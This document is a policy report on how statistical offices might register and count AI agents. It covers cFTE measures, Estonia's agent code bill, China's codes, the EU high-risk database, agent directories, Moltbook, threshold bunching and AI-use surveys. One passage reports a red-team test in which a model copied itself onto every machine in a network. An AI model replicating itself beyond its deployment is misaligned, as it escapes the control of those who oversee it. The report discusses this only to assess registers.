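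Firms could also log running time, which researchers already use to estimate the number of agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session as one agent. They calculate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A session that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, so it counts as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, whatever it produces. Li and Bye say their comparison covers only hours and that the quality of agents' work varies.

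Hours are harder to count than they seem, because agents spend much of their time waiting for people. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in such sessions waiting for human input. A firm with the same pattern would report five times as many hours if it included the waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For the retailer it probably matters very little, as long as customers get their answers.

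It would probably be best for firms to report tickets taken, tickets returned and the result of a sample check, and for the statistical office to calculate cFTE itself. It could publish one baseline for each common type of task, so that two retailers with identical agents would not be recorded as having 15 cFTE and 9 cFTE. To set the baselines, it would have to time people doing the work without AI, which will become harder as fewer people work that way. Less common tasks, such as those of a ten-person economics office, would have no baseline, so the statistical office could publish only spending and the number of deployments for them.

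## What do existing registers of AI agents record?

Governments and engineers have started to give AI agents identifiers, but statisticians have not yet agreed on what to count. Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill to create a code for people's agents, and China has issued its first agent identity codes. The European Union will require companies to list some AI systems in a database, and software developers run directories that help agents find each other. Nobody designed these for statistics, and none is known to collect figures on what agents produce.

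### Estonia's second personal code

On 17 June 2026 Kristen Michal, Estonia's prime minister, backed a plan for "AI ID codes", which would let software act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. In the examples given in the Estonian Government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a fixed amount. Without such limits, people may have to let an AI assistant do anything they can do online.

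Five days later, a government spokesperson said that much work remained before Estonia could issue a first code, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Some newspapers had meanwhile reported that Estonia was granting agents legal rights, which it did not plan to do.

The plan builds on the identity system that Estonians already use. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registers, banks and pharmacies file their records under it. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls the code "an address, not a lock", because knowing it gives no access to anything. To log in or sign a document, a person also needs a device such as an ID card and its PIN.

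Estonians can also authorise other people to act for them. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in with their own identity, and the tax and customs board's system records who gave the permission, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. The board alone offers more than 191 separate permissions. An AI bookkeeping agent cannot be authorised in this way and has to log in as its owner, so the board cannot tell whether the owner or the agent filed the return.

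In August, Ilves described a design in which a person could request a second code in the same format, probably starting with a 9. A separate register would hold the new codes and link each one to its owner. The owner could give permissions to the second code, as they would to an accountant. Ilves stresses that the code would not represent the agent. Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, points out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day, and needs only one extra identity for all of them.

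This is sensible for controlling access, but the register would count the people who delegate work rather than the agents that do it. A translator in Tartu might use one agent for tax, one to book flights and one to sort email, all under the same code. The register would show a single entry, even if the translator replaced all three agents or stopped using two of them. If two people shared one agent, the register could show two codes.

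### From a broad plan to one code each

Officials had only 12 days to comment on the draft bill, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. By 19 October, practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while the other ministries had said nothing.

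The government also reduced the plan's scope. Originally, both individuals and companies could register agents, and each person could have several. Now only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The count would be much the same as under Ilves's single code for many agents, because each person would have one entry either way. The total could not exceed the number of people eligible to register in a country of about 1.4 million.

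The exclusion of companies matters far more for economic statistics. An Estonian insurer whose claims agent does the work of 40 people would have no entry, but a student whose agent looks for cheap flights could have one.

Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said it could be dangerous if adopted as it stood, and recommended that ministries withhold their approval. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration would not by itself make an agent secure. The agent would also need a means of proving its identity and signing documents about as strong as an ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the whole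 system could become less secure.

Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* also reports that Estonia's data protection regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove. The doubt seems reasonable, because an entry would show only that the translator in Tartu had a code. Proving that the translator's agent had bought a particular ticket would take a secure signature on the purchase itself.

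Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), and still needs the consent of the Riigikogu, the country's parliament. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), the bill is meant to make clear whether a person or that person's agent has acted, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt.

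The code could still produce some useful figures, but they would come from the services that agents use, not from the register. A working group argues in a paper on Estonian AI, which ComplexDiscovery also covers, that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions. Those systems, for instance at a bank or the tax board, would then have to recognise agents and could count what they do. In a separate project, which RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes, Estonia's Information System Authority is working out how public institutions can verify an agent's authority and trace its actions.

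Ilves reports that Estonians use their electronic identities to log in nearly 500 million times a year. If agents' codes accounted for 2 per cent of these log-ins, a statistical office could publish a figure of about 10 million agent log-ins, broken down by service. This count would be a minimum, because people could still let agents use their ordinary log-ins, as they do now. It also would not measure output, since an agent might complete a tax return in one log-in and only check a balance in another.

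### China's first 2,000 codes

Unlike Estonia, China has already issued agent identity codes. The codes are part of its guidance standards for agents, GB/Z 185-2026, and it issued the first 2,000 or so in July 2026.

The standard's label shows that it is voluntary. China marks mandatory national standards GB, recommended ones GB/T and guidance documents GB/Z. A company may therefore ignore the standard unless a separate rule or a customer requires it.

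When a code is voluntary, growth in the register is hard to distinguish from growth in the number of agents. If the total rose from 2,000 to 20,000 in a year, companies might be running ten times as many agents, or they might be registering a larger share of them. Statisticians also could not scale up the total without knowing what share of eligible agents had codes. If 2,000 codes covered 1 per cent of eligible agents, there would be 200,000 agents, but at 0.1 per cent there would be 2 million.

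The companies that apply are also unlikely to be typical. A company that sells an agent to other businesses may want an official code to reassure its customers, while a bank that uses an agent to reconcile its own accounts has much less reason to apply. If providers and deployers both stored the code, a statistical office could still use it to match records, as it does with company numbers.

### The EU's list of high-risk systems

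The EU's AI Act will make registration compulsory, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. Providers were to start registering in August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

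The provider, usually the company that developed the system, will have to enter:

- its name and contact details, and the system's trade name;
- the system's intended purpose, with a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- the EU countries where the system is available;
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, and any certificate from an outside assessor.

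Most of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section. The fields do not include sales, number of users, work done or electricity use.

Each entry in the database covers one product, and most private companies that only use a system do not have to register. If 500 insurers buy the same system for pricing life insurance, the database will contain one entry. If ten other insurers each build their own, it will contain ten more, even though those ten may do far less business than the 500.

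Public authorities will have to register their use of high-risk systems. Before a town council uses such a system to decide who receives benefits, for example, it will have to add its own entry to the database, with a link to the provider's entry and a summary of its assessment of the effects on people's rights. This part of the database is fairly close to a list of deployments. A statistical office could use it to count the public bodies that use AI for a given purpose, and could also ask a sample of them how much work the systems do.

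The high-risk category only partly overlaps with AI agents. A formula that scores borrowers may be high-risk even though it does not carry out multi-step tasks. An AI agent that handles motor insurance claims does carry out such tasks, but it is not among the listed uses. The only insurance uses listed are pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance.

The status field records when a provider takes a product off the market, not when customers stop using it. An insurer might keep using a withdrawn system for five years, or stop using one that the provider still sells.

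### Names and certificates

Engineers have a different reason to register agents. One company's agent has to find another's and check that it is genuine before sending it work. The domain name system (DNS) solved a similar problem for websites by giving computers a directory that turns a web address into a location on the internet.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed a directory for agents, the Agent Name Service, in 2025. A company registers an agent under a structured name that includes its function, provider, version and communication protocol. Another agent can look up the name to find out where to connect, then use the registered agent's digital certificate to check that it has reached the right one.

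Others want to add agents to the existing DNS. According to CPO Magazine, which covers privacy and data protection, the agent identity efforts that were furthest along in June 2026 used SVCB, TXT and TLSA DNS records. Roughly, SVCB records give connection details, TXT records hold free text and TLSA records tie a name to a certificate. A garage network could publish such records under its own web address so that an insurer's claims agent could find the agent that gives repair estimates.

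Because these names include a version number, every update adds a name to the directory, which would inflate a count of agents. A statistician could correct for this by ignoring the version. It would be harder to spot that a company had registered one service under several capabilities, such as "estimate" and "invoice".

Certificates expire, a feature that a statistical register could copy. The owner has to renew a certificate to keep an agent reachable, so the entry for an abandoned agent lapses without anyone having to report it. If certificates lasted 90 days, for example, an abandoned agent would drop out within about three months, whereas a closed firm can stay on a business register for years. But software can renew certificates automatically, in which case an idle agent might stay in the directory as long as its owner kept paying for the server.

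### ERC-8004, where anyone can register

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, may have the weakest entry requirements of any agent directory. Ethereum is a public ledger that no single company controls, and the standard went live on its main network in January 2026. Anyone with a blockchain account can register an agent by paying a transaction fee. The owner receives a numbered token, which they can sell. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact points.

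The list comes with two other registries, one where customers can leave feedback on an agent and one where outside checkers can record whether its work was correct. The designers wanted strangers to be able to judge each other's agents without relying on a central authority. They acknowledged that the standard could not guarantee that an agent had the abilities its owner advertised, and that people could use fake accounts to inflate ratings.

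Nobody checks the entries, so their number is a poor guide to the number of working agents. The tens of thousands of template-based entries in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* are not necessarily fake. Five hundred entries from the same template could be real deployments by 500 small shops that each set up a customer service agent, or they could come from one person who hopes for a future reward and may not have deployed any agents. Both cases look the same in the list of descriptions, so a statistician would need to know who owned the entries and whether the agents did anything.

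The ledger shows which account owns each token, but one person can open any number of accounts. It is also hard to tell whether an agent is active. An agent without feedback might be idle, or its customers might not have left any. The file includes a field for whether the agent is active, but the owner has to keep it up to date. An agent may also have entries on several blockchains, and a statistician who added up the totals would count it more than once unless its owner had linked the entries.

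ERC-8004 has an advantage over the proposed DEAI register because its entries and their dates are public, so researchers can check them without permission. People know about the templates only because of this access. An official register with confidential returns might contain just as many dubious entries, but only the office running it could detect them.

### Moltbook's missing owners

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was not meant to be a register, but people widely quoted its number of accounts as though it were a census. Within days it reported about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that the forum had left its database exposed and that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each.

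The average is probably a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts to show that the forum set no limit. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, the remaining million come to about 59 per owner, and a few other people with scripts could have registered most of them. Wiz also found that the forum could not check whether an account belonged to an AI, so some of the agents may have been people.

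The number of owners was much more informative than the number of agents because it was harder to inflate and gave a better idea of how many people had tried the forum. It would be useful for any official register to count both agents and the firms responsible for them. If the number of agents doubled in a month while the number of firms stayed the same, officials would know to check for duplicates before reporting growth.

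Proof of ownership would make such checks easier. CPO Magazine reports that World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin, offers a toolkit that lets an agent prove that a human manages it before it gets access to a platform. This could exclude accounts with nobody behind them, but it would not stop one person from running 88 agents unless the platform also set a limit.

### Six lists of different things

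The size of each list depends heavily on its entry rules. Estonia's could have at most one entry per person, while a single researcher added half a million entries to Moltbook's. It therefore makes no sense to add these totals together or to compare countries by the length of their lists. Argentina could introduce another unit, the business. According to CPO Magazine, it is drafting a law to register businesses made up of AI agents without requiring an identifier for each agent.

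The table omits extra uses that a statistical office might find for each list. Its entry for China's code is based only on the standard's name and voluntary status.

| Register | Purpose | Unit | Who registers | Mandatory? | Termination recorded? | Output or energy reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code (bill) | To tell a person's actions from their agent's | Person who delegates | Individuals | No | At most, the end of the code | No |
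| China's agent identity code | To identify agents | Agent | Whoever applies for a code | No | Not known | None known |
| EU high-risk database | Public oversight of risky uses | AI product, plus its use by public bodies | Providers and public authorities | Yes, from December 2027 | Only withdrawal or recall of the product | No |
| Agent Name Service | To find agents and check that they are genuine | Named version of an agent | The agent's provider | No | Yes, when a certificate lapses or the provider cancels it | No |
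| ERC-8004 | To help strangers find and judge agents | Token | Anyone with a blockchain account | No | Only if the owner updates the file | No, only feedback and checks |
| Moltbook | To let agents post on a forum | Account | Owners, often through software | Only for posting | Not reliably | No |

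## Which agents would stay outside a register?

Even a compulsory register would leave out many agents. The law would exempt small ones, some firms would arrange their agents so that they counted as small, and others would go unreported because the people required to report them did not know about them. How much this matters depends on whether the missing agents resemble those on the register.

### Why exempt small agents?

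The main reason for a productivity threshold like DEAI's is that reporting on a small agent takes roughly as long as reporting on a large one. If a firm spends 100 hours a year checking a sample of an agent's answers, that equals 0.5 per cent of the work of an agent rated at 10 cFTE, but 5 per cent for one rated at 1 cFTE.

Value added tax (VAT) raises the same problem, and most countries that have it exempt firms with low sales. VoxEU's *Efficiency and welfare costs of VAT* estimates that compliance costs a British firm at the registration limit around 1 to 2 per cent of its turnover. With a limit of £85,000, that is about £850 to £1,700 a year.

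A threshold can save most of this work and lose fairly little data, as with American employer records. When Japan introduced VAT in 1989, firms with annual sales below 500m yen ($3.3m) could use a simplified calculation. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006) reports that 96.7 per cent of businesses were below that limit but had only 19 per cent of turnover. If agents' work were as concentrated, a register with a similar threshold would still cover about four-fifths of it.

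Governments could instead exempt small firms, whatever their agents do. Eurostat's survey of AI use, for example, covers only enterprises with at least 10 employees, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). A size threshold is easy to apply, but it would exempt firms that statisticians would want to find, such as one with six employees and agents that do the work of 60 people.

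### Just below the limit

Firms often cluster below a threshold, which economists call bunching. In 2021/22, 21,752 British businesses had a turnover between £84,000 and £85,000, just under the VAT threshold, and only 10,096 had between £85,000 and £86,000, according to *The VAT cliff edge*. Some seem to limit their growth on purpose. Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024) found that a firm's annual growth slows by about one percentage point as it approaches the threshold. Its costs also grow more slowly, which suggests that it really does less business and isn't just hiding sales.

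Bunching of this kind would barely affect a national total. The British government froze the limit in 2017-18 while prices kept rising. In OBR's *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), Britain's official budget forecaster expected the number of firms capping their turnover to rise from 23,000 to 44,000 by 2025-26, and the lost turnover from £110m to £350m. That comes to about £8,000 per firm. (The limit is now £90,000, according to Eastern Eye's *Small UK Businesses Curb Growth to Avoid £90K VAT Threshold*, so the forecast is out of date.)

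A tax on registered agents would give firms a strong reason to stay below the registration limit, but paperwork alone may be enough. Ichikawa, Arudchelvan and Onji (2019), in *Bunching of Small Businesses at the Value-Added Tax Threshold in Japan*, estimate that the exemption limit affected the behaviour of about 57,000 firms. They conclude that firms were mainly avoiding the administrative work, because bunching below the limit did not increase when Japan raised the tax rate in 2014 and made exemption more valuable. A register used only for statistics could also lead firms to stay below its limit.

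Some French firms stay just below a threshold of 50 employees, a response that would do more damage to a register. At 50, a firm has to set up a works council and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. In 2012 France had 1,600 companies with 49 employees and 600 with 50, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

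Many French firms that reported 49 employees on their tax returns had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that understated their workforce rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the threshold. A false headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll declaration could lead to heavy fines. Firms seem to have avoided works councils by under-reporting, since the share with a council jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent once the declared workforce passed 49.

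DEAI would also depend on figures that firms declare. A firm could lower its figure from 11 cFTE to 9 by comparing its agent with a faster worker, and agents have no payroll records that would expose the change. The nearest substitute is the model provider's bill. It doesn't measure output, but it could help officials spot a firm that declares 9 cFTE while spending as much as rivals that declare 40.

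Manufacturers can also design a product to stay below a limit. American owners must register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and the Chinese company DJI built its Mavic Mini to weigh 249 grams. South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?* describes a 199-gram version for Japan, where stricter flight rules began at 200 grams. That version had a smaller battery and could fly for 18 minutes instead of 30. A software company could do the same much more cheaply by selling an agent that stopped taking work at 9.9 cFTE.

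Japan and Britain have both since lowered a weight limit for drones. DroneXL's *Japan wants stricter rules for mini-drones* (2020) reported that Japan planned the change because more capable drones were appearing just under 200 grams. Owners there must now register any drone of 100 grams or more that they fly outdoors, according to the transport ministry, MLIT. In January 2026 Britain cut the weight above which pilots must pass an online test from 250 grams to 100. The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimates in *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* that this could affect up to 500,000 people. Lowering a limit for agents would also bring in a large group at once, so the number of registered agents would jump even though firms had not deployed any more of them.

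### One agent of 30 or four of 7.5

Splitting an agent is probably the easiest way for a firm to avoid a threshold. If the threshold were 10 cFTE, a retailer could run a 30 cFTE support agent as four agents of 7.5 cFTE each, and customers would notice no difference.

Splitting a company is much more trouble, and Japanese firms did it anyway. Under the simplified VAT calculation, the government assumed that most firms' inputs came to 80 per cent of sales. A firm with smaller inputs could keep part of the tax it had collected from customers:

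tax kept = tax rate × sales × (value added as a share of sales − 0.20)

At a tax rate of 3 per cent, a firm with sales of 500m yen and value added of 35 per cent kept 2.25m yen a year, or about $15,000. A firm with sales of 1bn yen kept nothing, but could keep 4.5m yen by splitting into two equal companies. One producer of television advertisements reportedly became four companies. Onji estimates that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 per cent of new companies in Japanese corporate groups between July 1988 and March 1991. Much of the response came within 18 months of the law taking effect. Still, 96.6 per cent of the revenue lost through the special treatment of small businesses had nothing to do with tax avoidance.

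The remedy is to add up all the deployments under common control and compare the total with the limit. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has a similar rule. Under its staff manual, *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, officials consider whether separate businesses have close financial, economic and organisational links. They must prove that an artificial separation avoided VAT, but not that anybody intended it to.

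HMRC distinguishes splits by function, such as a pub's drinks and its food; by place, such as a chain of launderettes; and by time, such as a succession of companies that each stop trading as they near the limit. Firms could split agents in all three ways. For instance, the retailer could retire its agent every three months and start an identical one under a new identifier, so that each did only 7.5 cFTE of work.

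Officials who argue that several businesses are in fact one must prove it, and HMRC has lost such cases because it lacked the information to answer the trader's arguments. HMRC's power to treat linked businesses as one also applies only from a current or future date, according to Tax Adviser's *Better together?*. A statistical office with the same limitation could not correct its old figures. If it discovered the retailer's four agents in June, 30 cFTE of work would appear to have started in June.

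Firms would have to list every agent they use, however small, before they knew whether they had to register. An estate agency with 50 agents of 0.3 cFTE each, for example, would have a total of 15 cFTE and be over the limit. To reduce the burden, the office could accept one combined entry for a firm's small agents and ask for separate entries only for agents above, say, 2 cFTE. It could use the business register to see which companies belong to the same group.

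### Agents that are hard to report

Some agents would be missing from a register even if every firm were honest. One group runs on open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. The model's developer can't see how people use it, and a firm that runs it on its own servers gets no cloud bill. Only that firm could report the agent. Its figures might be quite good, since it would have its own logs and electricity meter, but nobody else could check them.

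It is unclear how common these agents are. About 26 per cent of Spanish firms that use AI have systems developed by their own employees, according to INE, Spain's statistical office. This share is a poor guide, because software written in-house may still call a rented model.

Agents that run abroad are a problem mainly if the duty to report falls on the wrong company. When an insurer in Kyiv rents an American company's model on Irish servers, Ukraine's statistical office can still ask the insurer. It would have much more trouble getting an answer from the American provider or the Irish data centre. VAT offers a precedent for including foreign companies. Tolley's *VAT registration* explains that businesses based outside the United Kingdom cannot use the UK's VAT threshold. Such a law is hard to enforce, though, against a company with no staff or property in the country. If Ireland counted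 agents by server and Ukraine by deployer, both would count the insurer's agent.

Some agents abroad do not belong on a domestic register. If a British retailer pays an Indian call centre whose AI agents answer the retailer's customers, the call centre is the deployer. Britain imports a service, and the agents' work is part of India's production.

Agents inside purchased software are harder to deal with. Suppose an accounting package includes an agent that chases unpaid invoices and does 0.2 cFTE of work for each of 3,000 small firms. If the customers had to report, the register would contain none of the 600 cFTE, because no customer would reach the reporting limit. Many might not know that the package contained an agent. If the software company had to report, the register would contain all 600, but under the software industry instead of the industries of the restaurants and builders that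 use the package.

If the software company and its large customers both reported, the register would count some work twice. For example, if a large customer used the same package for another 15 cFTE, the software company would report 615 and the customer 15, so the register would show 630 instead of 615. The software company could prevent this by listing its large customers separately, with their business numbers.

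Employees also use agents that their employer does not know about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations now have unapproved agents in use and that directors are often unaware of them. A provider may know that somebody has a personal account but not where that person works. Suppose 200 people in a company of 600 each have an agent that does two hours of work a week. Over 46 weeks, these agents would do 18,400 hours of work, or 9.2 cFTE, but the company would probably report zero.

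| Agent | Deployer | Model provider | Cloud company | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Can report, but hard to check | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Low |
| Agent run abroad for a domestic firm | Can report | Can see usage, but is hard to compel | Can see computing, but is hard to compel | Two countries may count it |
| Agent inside purchased software | Customer may not know; the software company does | Sees only the software company's usage | Sees only computing | Software company and large customers |
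| Informal use by staff | Often does not know | Sees an account, perhaps not the employer | Sees only computing | Low, unless providers also report |

Deployers should probably be required to report, with software companies reporting on behalf of their small customers. Model providers and cloud companies could supply totals as a check, as payroll records did in France. The office should not add those totals to the deployers' figures, because it might then count an insurer's 100 cFTE three times, once each from the insurer, the provider and the cloud company.

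### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha and colleagues would enforce registration mostly through trade. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a firm registers an agent in its own name, together with a legal document that sets out what the agent may do. The agent carries a digital credential based on this entry. When an insurer's claims agent orders a repair, for example, the garage's software checks that the credential is valid and covers the order. The garage refuses the order if either check fails.

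A garage could adopt this policy without waiting for other firms. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

The pressure to register would grow with the number of firms that turn away unregistered agents. If one garage in ten did so, the insurer might use the other nine. If eight in ten did, its agent could hardly do its job. But early on, when only one agent in 20 is registered, a garage that insists on registration loses the business of the other 19. Blycha and colleagues therefore want governments to require registration before unregistered agents are in widespread use.

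AULA's proponents, who are developing some of its protocols, expect it to reduce harm more as the share of registered agents rises. The simulations meant to measure this effect have not yet produced published results, and nobody has measured how registration affects the economy.

An AULA register would contain identities and legal records but not output, so DEAI's reports would have to come from another source. It would also list each copy of an agent separately under the original, so statisticians would have to leave out the copies.

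Trading partners cannot enforce registration on an agent that never trades, such as one that reconciles invoices inside a supermarket chain. Blycha and colleagues would have the supermarket's own systems refuse any agent not registered in the chain's name. This could help an honest firm find agents that its staff had brought in. But a firm that did not want to report could leave out the checks, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their security analysis still has to address actions that involve no other participant in the system.

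Accounting rules might give firms a better reason to register internal agents. A firm that develops its own agent can record the cost as an asset only if it can show, among other things, that it controls something distinct. Once the firm has booked a cost as an expense, it cannot move that cost to the balance sheet. Blycha and colleagues argue that registering an agent at the start would supply part of the evidence. That might persuade a supermarket that had spent $5m developing its invoice agent to register it, but would make little difference to one that rented the agent by the month.

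Some agents may not have a deployer. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team of an openly available model. In four of five trials, the model copied itself to all eight machines in a network, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Nobody would register such an agent. Under AULA, firms could refuse to sell it computing power or buy its work, but this would not remove it from machines it had already taken over.

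### Which gaps can statisticians correct?

Random gaps are fairly easy to correct. If agents do 10,000 cFTE of work and a random tenth of it goes unreported, the register will show 9,000. A statistical office that knows the missing share can divide by 0.9 to get the right total. Even if it doesn't know the share, growth figures will be about right as long as the share stays the same.

The gaps in an agent register would mostly be systematic. The missing agents would tend to be small, internal, built into other software or just below the registration threshold, so scaling up from registered agents would give the wrong mix of industries and tasks. The missing share would also change over time, which would distort trends.

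Suppose 1,000 agents trade with other firms and 1,000 work only inside one, and neither number changes for five years. Refusals to deal with unregistered agents raise registration among the trading agents from 20 to 90 per cent, while it stays at 20 per cent among the internal ones. The register grows from 400 agents to 1,100, an increase of 175 per cent.

A fixed threshold would cause a similar error when agents improve. If a new model raised the work of 1,000 deployments from 8 cFTE each to 12, their total work would rise by half, from 8,000 cFTE to 12,000. But a register with a threshold of 10 cFTE per deployment would show a rise from zero to 12,000.

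A lower limit would reduce these errors but put the largest burden on the firms least able to bear it. Surveying a random sample of firms below the limit would take much less time. If there were 200,000 such firms and each needed ten hours to list its agents and estimate their work, they would spend 2 million hours if all of them reported and 20,000 if only a sample of 2,000 did.

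## Could other data answer the same questions?

An authority that wanted to know what AI agents do in its economy would probably start with five questions:

- How many firms use agents?
- Which jobs do they give them?
- How much work do the agents do?
- What do firms pay for them?
- How do they affect firms' output and staff?

Other sources could provide data on these questions without an identifier for each agent. Statistical offices already survey firms about AI, AI companies hold records of how customers use their models, and economists have estimated total spending on AI. Two American senators also want large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

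### What firms tell the US Census Bureau

The Census Bureau publishes figures on AI use every two weeks from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each round goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent of businesses with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure was 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025. Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison's October averages are about 41 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21 per cent for those with five to nine.

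The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has no separate question about agents and lists "virtual agents" only as one example of AI. An insurer whose claims agent does the work of 40 people and a café owner who had asked a chatbot to improve the menu would both tick "yes" to using AI.

The Bureau has twice added more detailed questions, most recently between November 2025 and February 2026. Firms reported which of 15 business functions used AI, and whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 per cent of firms with AI used it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 per cent. Two-thirds used AI only to help employees with their tasks. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, 71 per cent said the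 number was small.

These answers give a decent idea of where firms use AI in general, but they don't reliably show how much work it does, because "a small number" of tasks could mean a single task that an agent performs 120,000 times a year.

The Bureau also asked how AI had affected total employment. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 2.3 per cent of firms said employment had increased, 2.0 per cent said it had decreased and 95.7 per cent reported no change. These are shares of firms, so they can't show how many jobs were involved. Among 1,000 firms, 23 might each hire one person because of AI, 19 might each cut one job, and one insurer might cut 400. More firms would have grown than shrunk, but there would be 396 fewer jobs.

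The detailed answers can still be useful. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions, and made more changes and purchases to support it, were more likely to report job cuts. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the researchers allowed for the other two factors. A firm that builds AI into a business function is probably closer to deploying an agent than one whose staff use a chatbot, which is a reason to ask about agents separately. But this is only a correlation, and firms already planning cuts may have invested more in AI.

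Only about 10 per cent of firms replied to the detailed questions, which were voluntary. The 117,000 replies were enough to make random error very small, but the results would still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms. Because the survey is produced so quickly, the U.S. Census Bureau does not edit the replies, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. If a firm misunderstands a question, its wrong answer therefore stays in the results.

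Firms' forecasts of their AI use have been fairly accurate, which is some reassurance. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' plans implied a rate of 22 per cent within six months, and the rate in late June was 21.7 per cent.

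### From 10 per cent to 69 per cent

Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from the new wording, which allowed firms to include AI used in marketing, accounting and administration.

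Eurostat coordinates a survey in 32 countries that asks firms whether they use any of a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any purpose. The item closest to agents covers AI that automates workflows or helps with decisions, which includes software much older than today's agents. In Britain, the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey also gives firms a list of AI technologies.

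In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied that ratio to the United States and predicted that 34 per cent of American firms would report using AI for any purpose. After the Bureau broadened its question, only 17 per cent did. The economists think the European survey's list of AI technologies may explain part of the difference. That seems plausible, since a firm might not think of its dictation software as AI unless the form listed speech recognition.

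Other sources produce much higher figures. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a firm as using AI if it pays for an AI product. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share at 46.6 per cent, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that it had passed half by September. Payment records are better evidence than respondents' memories, but Ramp's customers may not be typical American businesses, and its data would miss free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI.

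| Source | What counted as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2025 | Use in producing goods or services in the last two weeks | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 17% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | Employees' use of AI in their work | 23% |
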